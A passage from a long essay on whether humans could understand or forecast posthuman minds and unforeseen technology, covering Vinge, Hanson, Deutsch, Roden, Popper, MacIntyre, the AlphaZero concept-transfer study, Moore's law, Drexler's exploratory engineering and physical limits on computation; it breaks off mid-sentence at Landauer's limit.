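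Still, what humans can understand does limit what they can forecast. If nobody could follow a posthuman's thinking even when the posthuman was there to answer questions, nobody could write a detailed and intelligible account of that thinking fifty years earlier.

### Humans and goldfish

Vinge compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. A goldfish may learn that a hand above the tank means food, but nobody could teach it what a mortgage is. If posthumans are as far above us as we are above goldfish, we should expect to understand them no better than goldfish understand us.

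Hanson replied in 1998 that this treats intelligence as a ladder, on which no creature can understand another that stands well above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Presumably they don't understand other goldfish either. Humans have a general language, in which they can make claims about things they have never met, and several sciences that deal with minds. Hanson believed people could already use these to understand a good deal about many possible minds, including some much more capable than their own. He granted that the best account of the most competitive new minds might need concepts nobody had developed yet, but he saw little reason to think nobody could explain them to us.

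Hanson's example of computer programs is less convincing. He wrote that even some very stupid programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. A program of that period could store the sentence "a mortgage is a loan" and draw conclusions from it, but it probably did not understand mortgages. A human who could only repeat a posthuman's sentences and draw conclusions from them would be in much the same position.

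Hal Finney, who took part in the mailing-list discussion that year, took a similar comparison, with insects, more literally. He doubted that insects understand anything, so he asked whether their built-in models of the world work on people. They often do. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some humans try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people successfully. Finney concluded that we, like the dog with the leash, might draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

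Vinge's other comparison, with chimpanzees, is harder to dismiss, because chimpanzees are much closer to us and still can't learn what a mortgage is. After the two lines separated, our ancestors acquired general language, and nobody could have explained this step to the apes who lived before it. The dispute is over whether another such step lies ahead. Hanson doubts it because theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, and humans are already on the general side.

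### Universal computers and universal explainers

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one such machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any calculation that any other can. A person with enough paper and patience can do the same. If a posthuman's thinking is a computation, a human could perform every step of it.

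Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators in 1998, based his argument on this. He pictured all truths as a square and everything humanity has learned as a branching tree inside it. A newborn superintelligence might find the whole tree obvious and quickly explore several more layers of branches, but it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded human with enough time might follow it there. Sullivan compared the two minds to computers with 16 megabytes and 4 kilobytes of memory. One has about four thousand times as much memory as the other, but both are computers. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no evidence of anything that far above us. His thesis was that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility". He added the corollary that he might never know if he was wrong.

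The corollary is a fair warning, because an idea that humans could not grasp might look like noise to us. There are also two practical difficulties, the first of which is time. By the lower of Kurzweil's estimates, a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. Someone working through them on paper at one per second would need about 317 million years to reproduce one second of human thought, and longer to reproduce a second of a posthuman's.

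Performing every step of a computation doesn't amount to understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a story about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language. Searle's critics often reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't understand it, and a human who calculated a posthuman's thoughts by hand would be in the same position.

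David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, has an argument that partly avoids both difficulties. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he maintains that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any being could. Understanding the Sun doesn't require following each of its atoms, and understanding a posthuman would not require repeating each of its calculations. The argument runs roughly as follows:

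1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
2. A posthuman mind is a physical process, so it differs from a human mind only in its program, its speed and its memory.
3. People can make up for a lack of speed or memory with computers and other aids.
4. People can also change their own "program", because they can create new ideas without any known limit.
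5. So no explanation is permanently closed to them.

The fourth step is the weak one, because nobody has proved a theorem about explanation to match Turing's about calculation. People have kept finding new explanations, which is some evidence that they can go on doing so, but they could hardly have noticed the ones they were unable to find. Deutsch argues that a world with an inexplicable region would be no better, as far as anyone could tell, than one in which gods interfere at whim, since what happens inside the explicable region would depend on what lies outside it. This seems too strong, because something can be inexplicable to one kind of mind and explicable to another. A dog will never understand many of the decisions made in its house, but the people who make them do.

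The third step changes the question. Suppose the shortest adequate explanation of one posthuman decision takes a trillion words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 7,600 years without sleep. Deutsch can answer that people might enlarge their memories and speed up their brains until they could read it in an afternoon. But those people would then be posthuman themselves, and nobody doubted that posthumans could understand each other. For someone with an ordinary brain who wants a forecast now, it makes little difference whether the explanation is impossible to understand in principle or just too long to read.

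Hanson also argued that only individuals face the problem of length, because groups already understand things that no single member does. Sullivan made the same observation about the Boeing 747. This reply works for some purposes. A team of specialists could describe a posthuman economy in forty volumes even if nobody could keep all forty in mind. The reply works less well for a single train of thought, where how the parts relate to one another matters most.

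### A modest self on top of a vast organization

Vinge also offered a more level-headed picture of a superhuman, with a self no deeper than a human one and a huge unconscious organization beneath it. He explained it through the *society of mind*, AI researcher Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind consists of many small agents that are not intelligent on their own. In Vinge's version, the agent at the top makes decisions based on what the lower agents send up.

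A person could probably have a pleasant conversation with the agent at the top and still not understand how its mind works. The agent might say it chose a plan because the plan felt right. That reason is intelligible, but it doesn't explain why the agent's plans are so good, and the agent itself might not know. Human experts are often like this. A chess master, for example, may see the right move at a glance without being able to say how.

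Sullivan pointed out on the mailing list that large companies already have this structure. A chief executive with an ordinary brain makes decisions based on more prior work than any one person could do, and the consequences are too complex for any one person to manage. If the comparison is fair, it is encouraging, since economists and historians understand companies reasonably well. But a company's internal messages are in human language, and its parts are people whom an investigator can interview.

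### Roden's case for waiting

The most developed philosophical argument that humans may be unable to understand posthuman minds comes from David Roden, then at the Open University in Britain. His position, *speculative posthumanism*, claims only that technical change could make our descendants no longer human. Unlike transhumanism, it doesn't recommend this. According to the publisher's summary of his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, Roden criticizes both sides of the debate about human enhancement for imagining our successors as improved or degraded versions of us.

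*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) defines a posthuman by its independence from humans rather than by capacities far outside the human range. Roden uses the term *Wide Human* for the network of people and the things that depend on them and support them, such as cities, languages, domestic animals and toothbrushes. A *wide descendant* is anything that arises from part of this network through a technically mediated process, whether by birth, engineering or both. Under the *disconnection thesis*, a posthuman is a wide descendant that technical alteration has enabled to leave the network and live independently, or a descendant of such a being. A brilliant machine that needed humans to build and power it would therefore not qualify, but a much less intelligent one might if it could survive and reproduce in the wild.

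This definition deliberately leaves open what posthumans are like. Roden argues from it to ignorance in several steps:

1. Many different technologies might lead to a disconnection, and they need have little else in common.
2. The only sure way to find out whether one of them is feasible is to build a working model or prototype.
3. A disconnection would have no precedent, so it is plausibly a case of *diachronic emergence*, in which a process produces something that nobody could have inferred from its starting state.
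4. So nobody can predict the morally important features of posthumans before they exist.

If this is right, people can find out what posthumans are like only by meeting them, making them or becoming them.

Roden is much more pessimistic about predicting posthumans than about understanding them. A new phenomenon is emergent in this sense only the first time it occurs, because afterwards observers can recognize the conditions that produced it. He also denies that humans have a fixed essence, so he sees no reason to think there is a fixed set of things humans can never interpret. The technology that produced posthumans might even produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways, and "Posthuman Studies" might become a viable field of research.

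The argument from the definition to our ignorance of posthumans is weaker than it looks, because what a definition leaves open might still be found out by other means. "The next person to come through the door" doesn't specify a height, yet anyone can say that the person will be under three meters tall. Physical limits, for instance, would apply to posthumans whatever their origin. A forecaster could also run a simulation, which diachronic emergence allows, although a simulation detailed enough to reveal how a posthuman thinks might itself be a posthuman. Roden's argument is strongest against forecasts of minds and values, and weak against less detailed ones.

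### Agents that nobody could recognize

Roden's later *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) is more radical. It distinguishes two versions of his view by what they count as an agent. *Bounded* posthumanism assumes that every agent must resemble a person in certain ways, perhaps by using language or answering to reasons. *Unbounded* posthumanism drops that assumption. Roden at first still requires an agent to maintain itself, but then questions even this.

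His main example is the *hyperplastic* agent, which can make arbitrarily small changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. Suppose that mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other. Before changing itself, a hyperplastic agent could not work out what it would believe or want afterwards. It would therefore have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and people who tried to interpret it with those concepts would fail.

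Roden's argument seems to have a gap. People can't derive alertness from chemistry either, but they know from experience that coffee makes them more alert. A hyperplastic agent might learn similar rules of thumb about itself, in which case talk of beliefs and wants would still be useful to it. Roden would presumably answer that an agent that keeps changing in new ways has little past experience to learn from. He also admits that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours. He offers the example as a warning against taking our idea of an agent too much for granted.

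Roden also argues from *dark phenomena*, parts of experience that a person has but can barely understand or describe. People can see differences between shades of color that are too fine to remember a moment later. The experience of time seems continuous, but nobody can examine it closely enough to check. If introspection is this poor a guide even to human experience, philosophers can't use it to establish what every possible mind must be like.

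On the unbounded view, if hyperplastic beings are agents, then some agents are things that nobody could recognize as agents. Roden presents the dispute over this result as an argument between the mythical monsters Scylla and Charybdis. Charybdis finds the result absurd and says that whatever we can't recognize as an agent isn't one. Roden resists this conclusion but accepts that the disconnection thesis then gives no principled way to tell when a disconnection has happened. This weakens his remedy, because people who can learn about posthumans only by meeting them need to be able to tell when they have met one.

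The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani rejects this way of thinking. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a review of Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit*, Moynihan (2019) contrasts intelligence as the power to be correct with intelligence as mere power. Negarestani holds the first view. If a thought can be correct, some standard applies to it, and a mind has to work its way up to such thoughts. His book follows an imaginary infant AI called Kanzi through this kind of education. According to *The philosophical disability of reason*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, Negarestani regards ineffable thought as a failure of mind. Moynihan compares the opposing camp to Mr Mystic, a character in an 1817 satire who keeps his estate in permanent fog and practices "wilful blindness".

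This is a useful reminder that obscurity isn't a sign of depth, but a standard may exist even if we can't apply it. Most people, for example, can't tell a correct proof in advanced geometry from a subtly wrong one. Roden has a related reply to philosophers who tie agency to shared social practices. He thinks their best account is that behavior belongs to such a practice if a competent interpreter would judge that it does, and he asks who counts as competent. If only humans do, the account assumes that every mind is intelligible to humans, but if posthumans can count too, it allows for minds that only posthumans can interpret.

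### What would it feel like?

A person might understand how a posthuman reasons without knowing what its life feels like. Bostrom, who raised this problem with his pleasure-filled universe, accepted that in this one respect posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He added that ordinary humans could still predict much of their behavior and even much about how their minds work. Alfsvåg (2015) quotes a transhumanist text that promises "novel states of consciousness that current human brains cannot access", along with more familiar goods such as love and serenity.

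Discussions of this problem usually start with a 1974 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by echoes, and Nagel argued that no amount of information about their brains would let us know how this feels to them. A review of Roden's book, *Posthuman Life*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares posthumans to Nagel's bat, since we might be just as unable to know what their experience is like.

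People can still learn some facts about an experience they have never had. A person born without color vision can learn that orange looks more like red than like blue, and that most people find it a warm color. Observers could similarly learn which sensations a posthuman can tell apart and which it seeks out. They would then know how its experiences relate to one another, but not how any of them feels.

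Posthuman experience might also lack the sense of being a single self that all human experience seems to share. Roden discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who links this sense to having one body that contains all our senses and muscles. A swarm of small moving processors might have experiences that belong to no one in particular, which we can describe in words but can't imagine. Roden suggests that this failure of imagination reflects how humans happen to think rather than what experience must be like. By contrast, an emulation of an ordinary person, the kind of mind Hanson later described in detail, might find most of its experiences quite familiar, if it had experiences at all.

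### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has worked out what this ignorance means for decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, such as the taste of durian, and *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about. Having a first child may be both. In one of her examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that it is wonderful but that no human could understand why.

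The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

Paul's difficulty is with the values, u. If the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to live through, and the chooser cannot know that, the chooser has no value for u to put into the formula, however accurate the probabilities are.

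Many philosophers reply that the chooser can rely on testimony, as patients do when they ask others how an operation went. Paul answers that the vampires say they are glad, but they judge by the tastes they gained when they changed, and a human who hates the thought of drinking blood may not want to acquire those tastes. Choosing to become posthuman raises the same difficulty, and nobody has done it yet, so there is no testimony to rely on. Paul's argument is compatible with choosing on other grounds. For example, someone who would otherwise die next week might accept any offer that includes survival.

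The bioethicist Søren Holm raises the problem for whole futures in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (2016). He begins by noting that people who evolve beyond humanity are an old theme of science fiction. Fiction is an unreliable guide to the value of such futures because authors can decide how good their worlds are. Roden cites Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a trading system called Economics 2.0 replaces conscious people with software agents and grinds up inhabited planets. Stross can make this future dreadful, but a person facing real posthumans couldn't assume that a world with them and without us was worse.

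Roden describes the result as an impasse. People have a duty to judge what their technology may lead to, but they may be unable to judge the most important consequences. His solution is that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we have an interest in creating or becoming them. One objection is that a disconnection might go very badly, and it would be too late to evaluate it then. Roden replies that a ban on everything with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A more moderate rule would restrict only technologies that show signs of danger, but he expects those signs to appear only when a disconnection is already close.

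That reply doesn't show that anyone should go ahead. People usually have only a small interest in knowing what something is like, and they rarely accept a serious risk of catastrophe to satisfy it. The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that posthumans might be agents without being moral agents, because reflection and deliberation are only part of morality, and Roden says too little about motivation and emotion. People could also study this in lesser machines before making any posthumans.

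### Learning from AlphaZero

Research on chess provides some evidence about whether people can learn from a mind that surpasses them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network produces a long list of internal numbers. The researchers looked for candidate concepts, which were patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse lines it had considered.

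They then discarded most of the candidates, keeping only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier version of AlphaZero improved on fresh positions after training on examples of it. It counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than patterns from human games did.

In the last stage, four leading grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, though some improved much more than others.

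The AlphaZero study is a real but small counterexample to the view that people can learn nothing from a mind that greatly outperforms them. With four players and no comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice or from luck in the choice of positions. The grandmasters learned from examples without written or spoken explanations, and choosing AlphaZero's move is weaker evidence of understanding than explaining why it works. More importantly, the study had excluded concepts that a weaker machine couldn't learn. It therefore shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but it can't show how much of that knowledge is beyond them.

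Understanding a posthuman could be harder than understanding AlphaZero, because the grandmasters had spent their lives playing the same game as AlphaZero, and nobody has that sort of preparation for a posthuman's interests. It could also be easier, because AlphaZero can't teach, while a posthuman that wanted us to understand could notice where we were confused and try another explanation.

### When answers arrive faster than understanding

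Mathematics offers a broader test, because machines now solve mathematical problems that the best humans could not. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

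The medallists accept that AI can solve important problems. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report that paraphrases their declaration at length, they object that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding. The proxy used to work well because a mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea on the way. Colleagues then discussed and simplified the idea until they could teach it to students, sometimes over decades or centuries. An AI company that uses open problems as a benchmark may get the answer without the new idea or the work of simplifying and teaching it. The medallists also complain that some companies rushed to announce solutions without taking the time to write them up properly or identify what was new in them.

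People could likewise check that a posthuman's answers were right, and even come to rely on them, while understanding very little about how it found them. But the medallists mostly describe a shortage of time. If machines produced a hundred important results a year and mathematicians could absorb only twenty, eight hundred would be waiting after a decade, even if every one was comprehensible. The declaration gives no reason to think any of these proofs is beyond human understanding in principle.

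Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages by many people, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a defect.

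This is a good example of Hanson's point about groups, but it comes from mathematics, where people chose the questions and can check every line of the answer. With a posthuman's motives and feelings, there would be no proof to check. Nguyen's village also needs trained people. The medallists point out that mathematicians set problems for students largely to develop the abilities that research requires. If students stopped working on problems because a machine could do them faster, fewer people would be able to understand the machine's later proofs.

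## Can anyone forecast technology that has not been invented?

So far, the difficulty of forecasting has come from minds more capable than ours. Some philosophers think forecasting fails much sooner, at the next important discovery, even if ordinary humans make it.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Karl Popper, who proposed the test of falsifiability, also wrote a short book against predicting history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), *historicism* means the view that the main task of the social sciences is to predict history by discovering the laws or rhythms behind it. Popper's chief example was Marx, who expected capitalism to give way to a classless society. He had worked out most of the book by 1935, but thought it showed only that historicism was an unproductive method. In the preface he added what he considered a refutation. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the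 future course of history?*, a blog post, quotes its steps, which are roughly these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that supports predictions as a theory in physics does.
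5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Few people would dispute that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Popper argued that we can't predict this growth, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it worked, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

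Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and he published one in *The Open Universe* (1982). It is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a computer will print the answer to a hard problem on Friday. If it could predict on Monday what it would print, it would already have the answer, so the answer would not be a future result.

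Karl Popper inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. This doesn't rule out prediction by outsiders. A physics teacher can forecast fairly well what a class will know by June, and visitors from a more advanced civilization could have told the physicists of 1890 what they were about to find. Whether future knowledge is predictable therefore depends on who is forecasting, as in Bostrom's objection to defining the Singularity by a failure of prediction.

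The second step is also more convincing about what will be discovered than about whether a discovery will happen. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to read the human genome within fifteen years, and they announced its completion in 2003. They could not have given the sequence in advance, but they correctly predicted that they would learn it. Nobody could have planned to discover radioactivity in the same way, because before 1896 nobody knew there was anything to look for.

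The third step goes too far, because something can strongly influence history without affecting every part of it. Popper conceded this in the same preface, where he limited his conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. For example, no discovery can make more people turn 80 in 2100 than were born in 2020. Medicine may change how many of them live that long, so a forecaster can be sure only of the maximum.

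### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's second step with a story in *After Virtue* (1981), which shows that predicting an invention in full means inventing it. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the hub and the axle, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it.

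MacIntyre wanted to undermine managers and officials who justify their power by claiming they can control events effectively. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* reports that he regarded such claims as false. Invention is only one of his four sources of unpredictability. The other three are that people can't predict choices they have yet to make, opponents try to mislead each other, and accidents happen. But he thought much of social life was predictable, including timetables and the number of colds people catch in winter.

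The words "in full" matter because people can describe some inventions before they know how to build them. Having the idea of the wheel was a large part of the work, but physicists were describing nuclear fusion power stations by the 1950s, and engineers spent the following decades trying to build one. We can also say what a whole brain emulation would have to do without knowing how to make one. MacIntyre's argument is strongest when an invention requires a new concept. A passage quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* gives the example of the ancient Romans, who could not predict what electronic computers would do to society because they had never thought of them. Campbell rejected Vinge's story for a similar reason, since an author who could write down a superhuman's best idea would already have had it.

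Neither argument involves superintelligence, and both apply to the Romans as well as to us. If they establish a prediction horizon, every society has had one, at the point where its next important new concept appears. The Singularity would only bring that horizon closer. For example, if such concepts now arrive every thirty years and research became a hundred times as fast, the horizon would be less than four months away.

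### Is Moore's law a law?

Kurzweil could accept all of this, because he doesn't need to foresee particular inventions. He extends a curve and leaves future engineers to find the inventions that keep it going. Popper separately objected to this procedure because a curve through past data describes a trend, not a law.

A law holds wherever its conditions are met. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, gives the example of a ceramic cup that will shatter if dropped from more than two feet. A trend, such as the growth of a city, belongs to a particular place and period, and it may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Most scientific predictions are conditional, in the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and Popper pointed out that modern society is none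 of these.

Bengoetxea (2025) applies this critique to transhumanists in *Miseria del transhumanismo* ("The Poverty of Transhumanism", a play on Popper's title), published in the Spanish journal *Argumentos de Razón Técnica*. The article mainly criticizes Moore's law, that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which extends exponential growth to technology in general. Bengoetxea argues that transhumanists have mistaken these trends for laws. Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity around 2045 would then be a prophecy, with no more scientific standing than Marx's.

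Moore's law fits the charge well. When Gordon Moore published his observation in 1965, the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years, whereas Newton never had to revise his law of gravity in this way. Keeping the trend going also took more and more researchers. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that each doubling needed more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

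Bengoetxea also borrows Popper's argument that history happens only once, so nobody can test a supposed law of history on new cases. This argument works against Kurzweil's broadest curve, which begins with the Big Bang, because there is only one universe to measure. It is weaker against narrower claims, such as the claim that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever total output doubles, because economists can test that on solar panels, aircraft and refrigerators.

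Max More, a philosopher who helped found the modern transhumanist movement, replies that transhumanism makes no specific predictions. It relies on a very general expectation of further progress and commits its supporters to certain values. Bengoetxea answers that a movement that neither predicts nor explains is of no interest as a source of knowledge, and that any movement could promise to work for a better future. This does little to weaken More's reply, since people can campaign for cleaner rivers without predicting that the rivers will be clean. But the reply doesn't defend Kurzweil's forecasts, which include dates.

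Four further arguments in the article concern the Singularity itself:

- Some problems have no algorithm and others would take hopelessly long to solve. Better hardware also requires mining, materials science and a great deal of capital.
- Complex systems can be so sensitive to small changes that nobody can foresee what they will do.
- Computer models of nature simplify it, sometimes too much.
- No process on Earth can grow exponentially forever, and it is unclear what it would mean for information to grow free of matter.

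The point about hardware seems the strongest, because even a very fast mind might have to wait for a mine to open. Unsolvable problems are less of an obstacle, since people can't solve them either and have still made plenty of progress. The argument from complexity is also a problem for Bengoetxea, who makes a long-range forecast about the growth of knowledge by concluding that many sciences will probably reach limits set by chaos, complexity and finite computing power this century.

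### What a conditional forecast claims

Bengoetxea reports that Popper did accept predictions from a trend if someone explained the trend by laws, together with the conditions that keep it going. A forecaster could then say that the number of components will double every two years for as long as those conditions last. This is a weaker claim than a law, because the conditions may not last. Mises Wire, an online magazine, mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and never made unconditional predictions.

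How long the conditions last can make a large difference to the result. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, in twenty years. If the conditions fail after ten years and growth stops, the factor is 2^5, or 32. This doesn't refute the conditional forecast, but anyone who planned for 1,024 will have expected far too much growth. Forecasters therefore have to name the conditions beforehand and say roughly how likely they are to last, because otherwise anyone could excuse a failed forecast by saying that the conditions changed.

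*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes strong from weak forecasts. Vinge made a strong one, arguing that a radical transformation of humanity was inevitable. Bostrom made a weaker one, which depended on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Fisher and Severini prefer the weaker forecast but doubt that it is as independent of the stronger one as it looks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil but relied on surveys of experts, many of whom may have got their expectations from the same tradition.

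A forecaster also has to decide what sort of curve the data follow. Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting curves to technological change, thinks Kurzweil has chosen the wrong one. In his view, anything that grows under competition eventually slows down, which produces an S-curve:

N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which N reaches half of K. At first the curve is almost the same as the exponential Ke^(r(t − t₀)). When N reaches a given fraction of K, it is lower than the exponential by exactly that fraction. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the two curves differ by 1 percent, which is easy to miss in real data. By the time the difference is obvious, N is already a substantial fraction of K.

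Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one slows down, so that overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks the whole succession may be the middle of one larger S-curve. According to Kurzweil, they disagree only about how long the leveling off will take. Modis also forecasts by extending trends. In 2005 he fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent.

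### Exploratory engineering

A limit found by fitting a curve is no more certain than the curve. It would be better to derive limits from physics, and we can sometimes derive both the least and the most that future technology could do.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), calls his way of finding the least *exploratory engineering*. It means working out from known physical law what people could build with tools they don't yet have, without forecasting that they will build it. Spaceflight provides a good precedent. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation,

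Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the speed a rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. A rocket needs to gain about 9.4 kilometers per second to reach orbit, counting losses on the way. With hydrogen and oxygen, vₑ can be about 4.4 kilometers per second, so the rocket must start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up. This is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks. Tsiolkovsky could not have drawn the pumps of the Saturn V or guessed who would pay for them.

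The method has four steps:

1. Use only physical laws that experiments have thoroughly confirmed.
2. Choose a design that is easy to analyze, even if another would perform better.
3. Leave generous margins for whatever remains uncertain.
4. Conclude that devices at least this good are possible.

The result is a *lower bound*. If one workable design reaches a certain level of performance, the best possible device performs at least as well. Later discoveries can only raise the bound, if the physics is right. This avoids Popper's problem, because the engineer doesn't need to know what anyone will discover. It also avoids MacIntyre's, because the device people eventually invent may look nothing like the one in the calculation.

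In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a mechanical computer in which sliding molecular rods block one another. He calculated that a processor with about a million of these interlocks would fit inside a cube 400 nanometers across, carry out about a billion instructions per second and use about 60 billionths of a watt. He expected electronic computers to be faster, but chose rods because their behavior was easier to calculate.

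### The quarrel over molecular manufacturing

Drexler proposed building such things by *molecular manufacturing*, in which tiny machines would guide reactive molecules into place one after another. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that this was impossible. He said that a machine would need to hold several neighboring atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release an atom that had bonded to them.

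Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to ribosomes, the structures in living cells that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Smalley replied in 2003 that biological machinery works in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said that his machines would use neither water nor enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells.

Ribosomes prove that machines can assemble molecules to order, but they are very different from the dry, diamond-like factories in *Nanosystems*. Smalley's objection was also too general. In 2003 a group in Japan used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place, by mechanical force alone. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that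 such manufacturing might reach. This conclusion conflicted with Drexler's claim to have calculated conservative values for those quantities.

The committee's conclusion points to a weakness in the third step of the method. Engineers can leave a margin for the problems they know about, but a design may fail because of one that nobody listed. This gives some support to Roden's claim that only a working prototype can settle whether a technology is feasible. A lower bound also doesn't show how to build a machine, which might only be possible with another machine of the same kind.

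A lower bound on what can be built also doesn't establish that people will pay for it. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and then the airlines gave it up. An exploratory engineer in 1950 could have been right that supersonic airliners were possible, but would have been wrong to conclude that people in 2010 would travel in them.

### Limits that no design can beat

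An *upper bound* has to cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. The physicist Michael Nielsen collected several examples of such bounds in his comment on Vinge for Hanson's 1998 discussion. Like Bostrom, Nielsen required little of a prediction, and he thought people could exclude some possibilities even if machines took over everything people cared about.

Nielsen's first example was the speed of light. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. Since there is no evidence that anyone can do this, both are very probably impossible. His second example was the *no-cloning theorem*, which two groups proved in 1982. According to this theorem, no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The proof relies only on facts about quantum mechanics known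 since the 1920s, so physicists could have deduced the limit more than fifty years earlier. Nielsen expected people to find more such limits in physics they already knew.

Nielsen's third example, from computer science, was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a circuit from a short description of it, when the circuit itself may be far too large to write out. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently. Nielsen said they had proved the same for quantum computers, but the proof does not cover those. Better hardware helps little with problems of this sort. If a problem takes 2^n steps for an input of length n, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle an input only about ten units longer in the same time.

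Popper's argument still has some force against predictions based on physical limits, because future physicists might revise relativity. They can't revise a theorem, although a clever mind might find a way to manage without solving the problem it concerns. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

In a 1999 paper, Anders Sandberg applied physical limits to "Jupiter brains", computers at least as big as planets. A larger computer has room for more components, but messages take longer to cross it. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth, and in that time a component that switches a billion times per second switches about 42 million times. A message would take nearly 17 minutes to cross a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit. Whatever it was made of, a mind of that size would therefore have to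 think slowly as a whole or leave most of its decisions to its parts.

### How much could a civilization compute?

Computers also produce heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, this comes to

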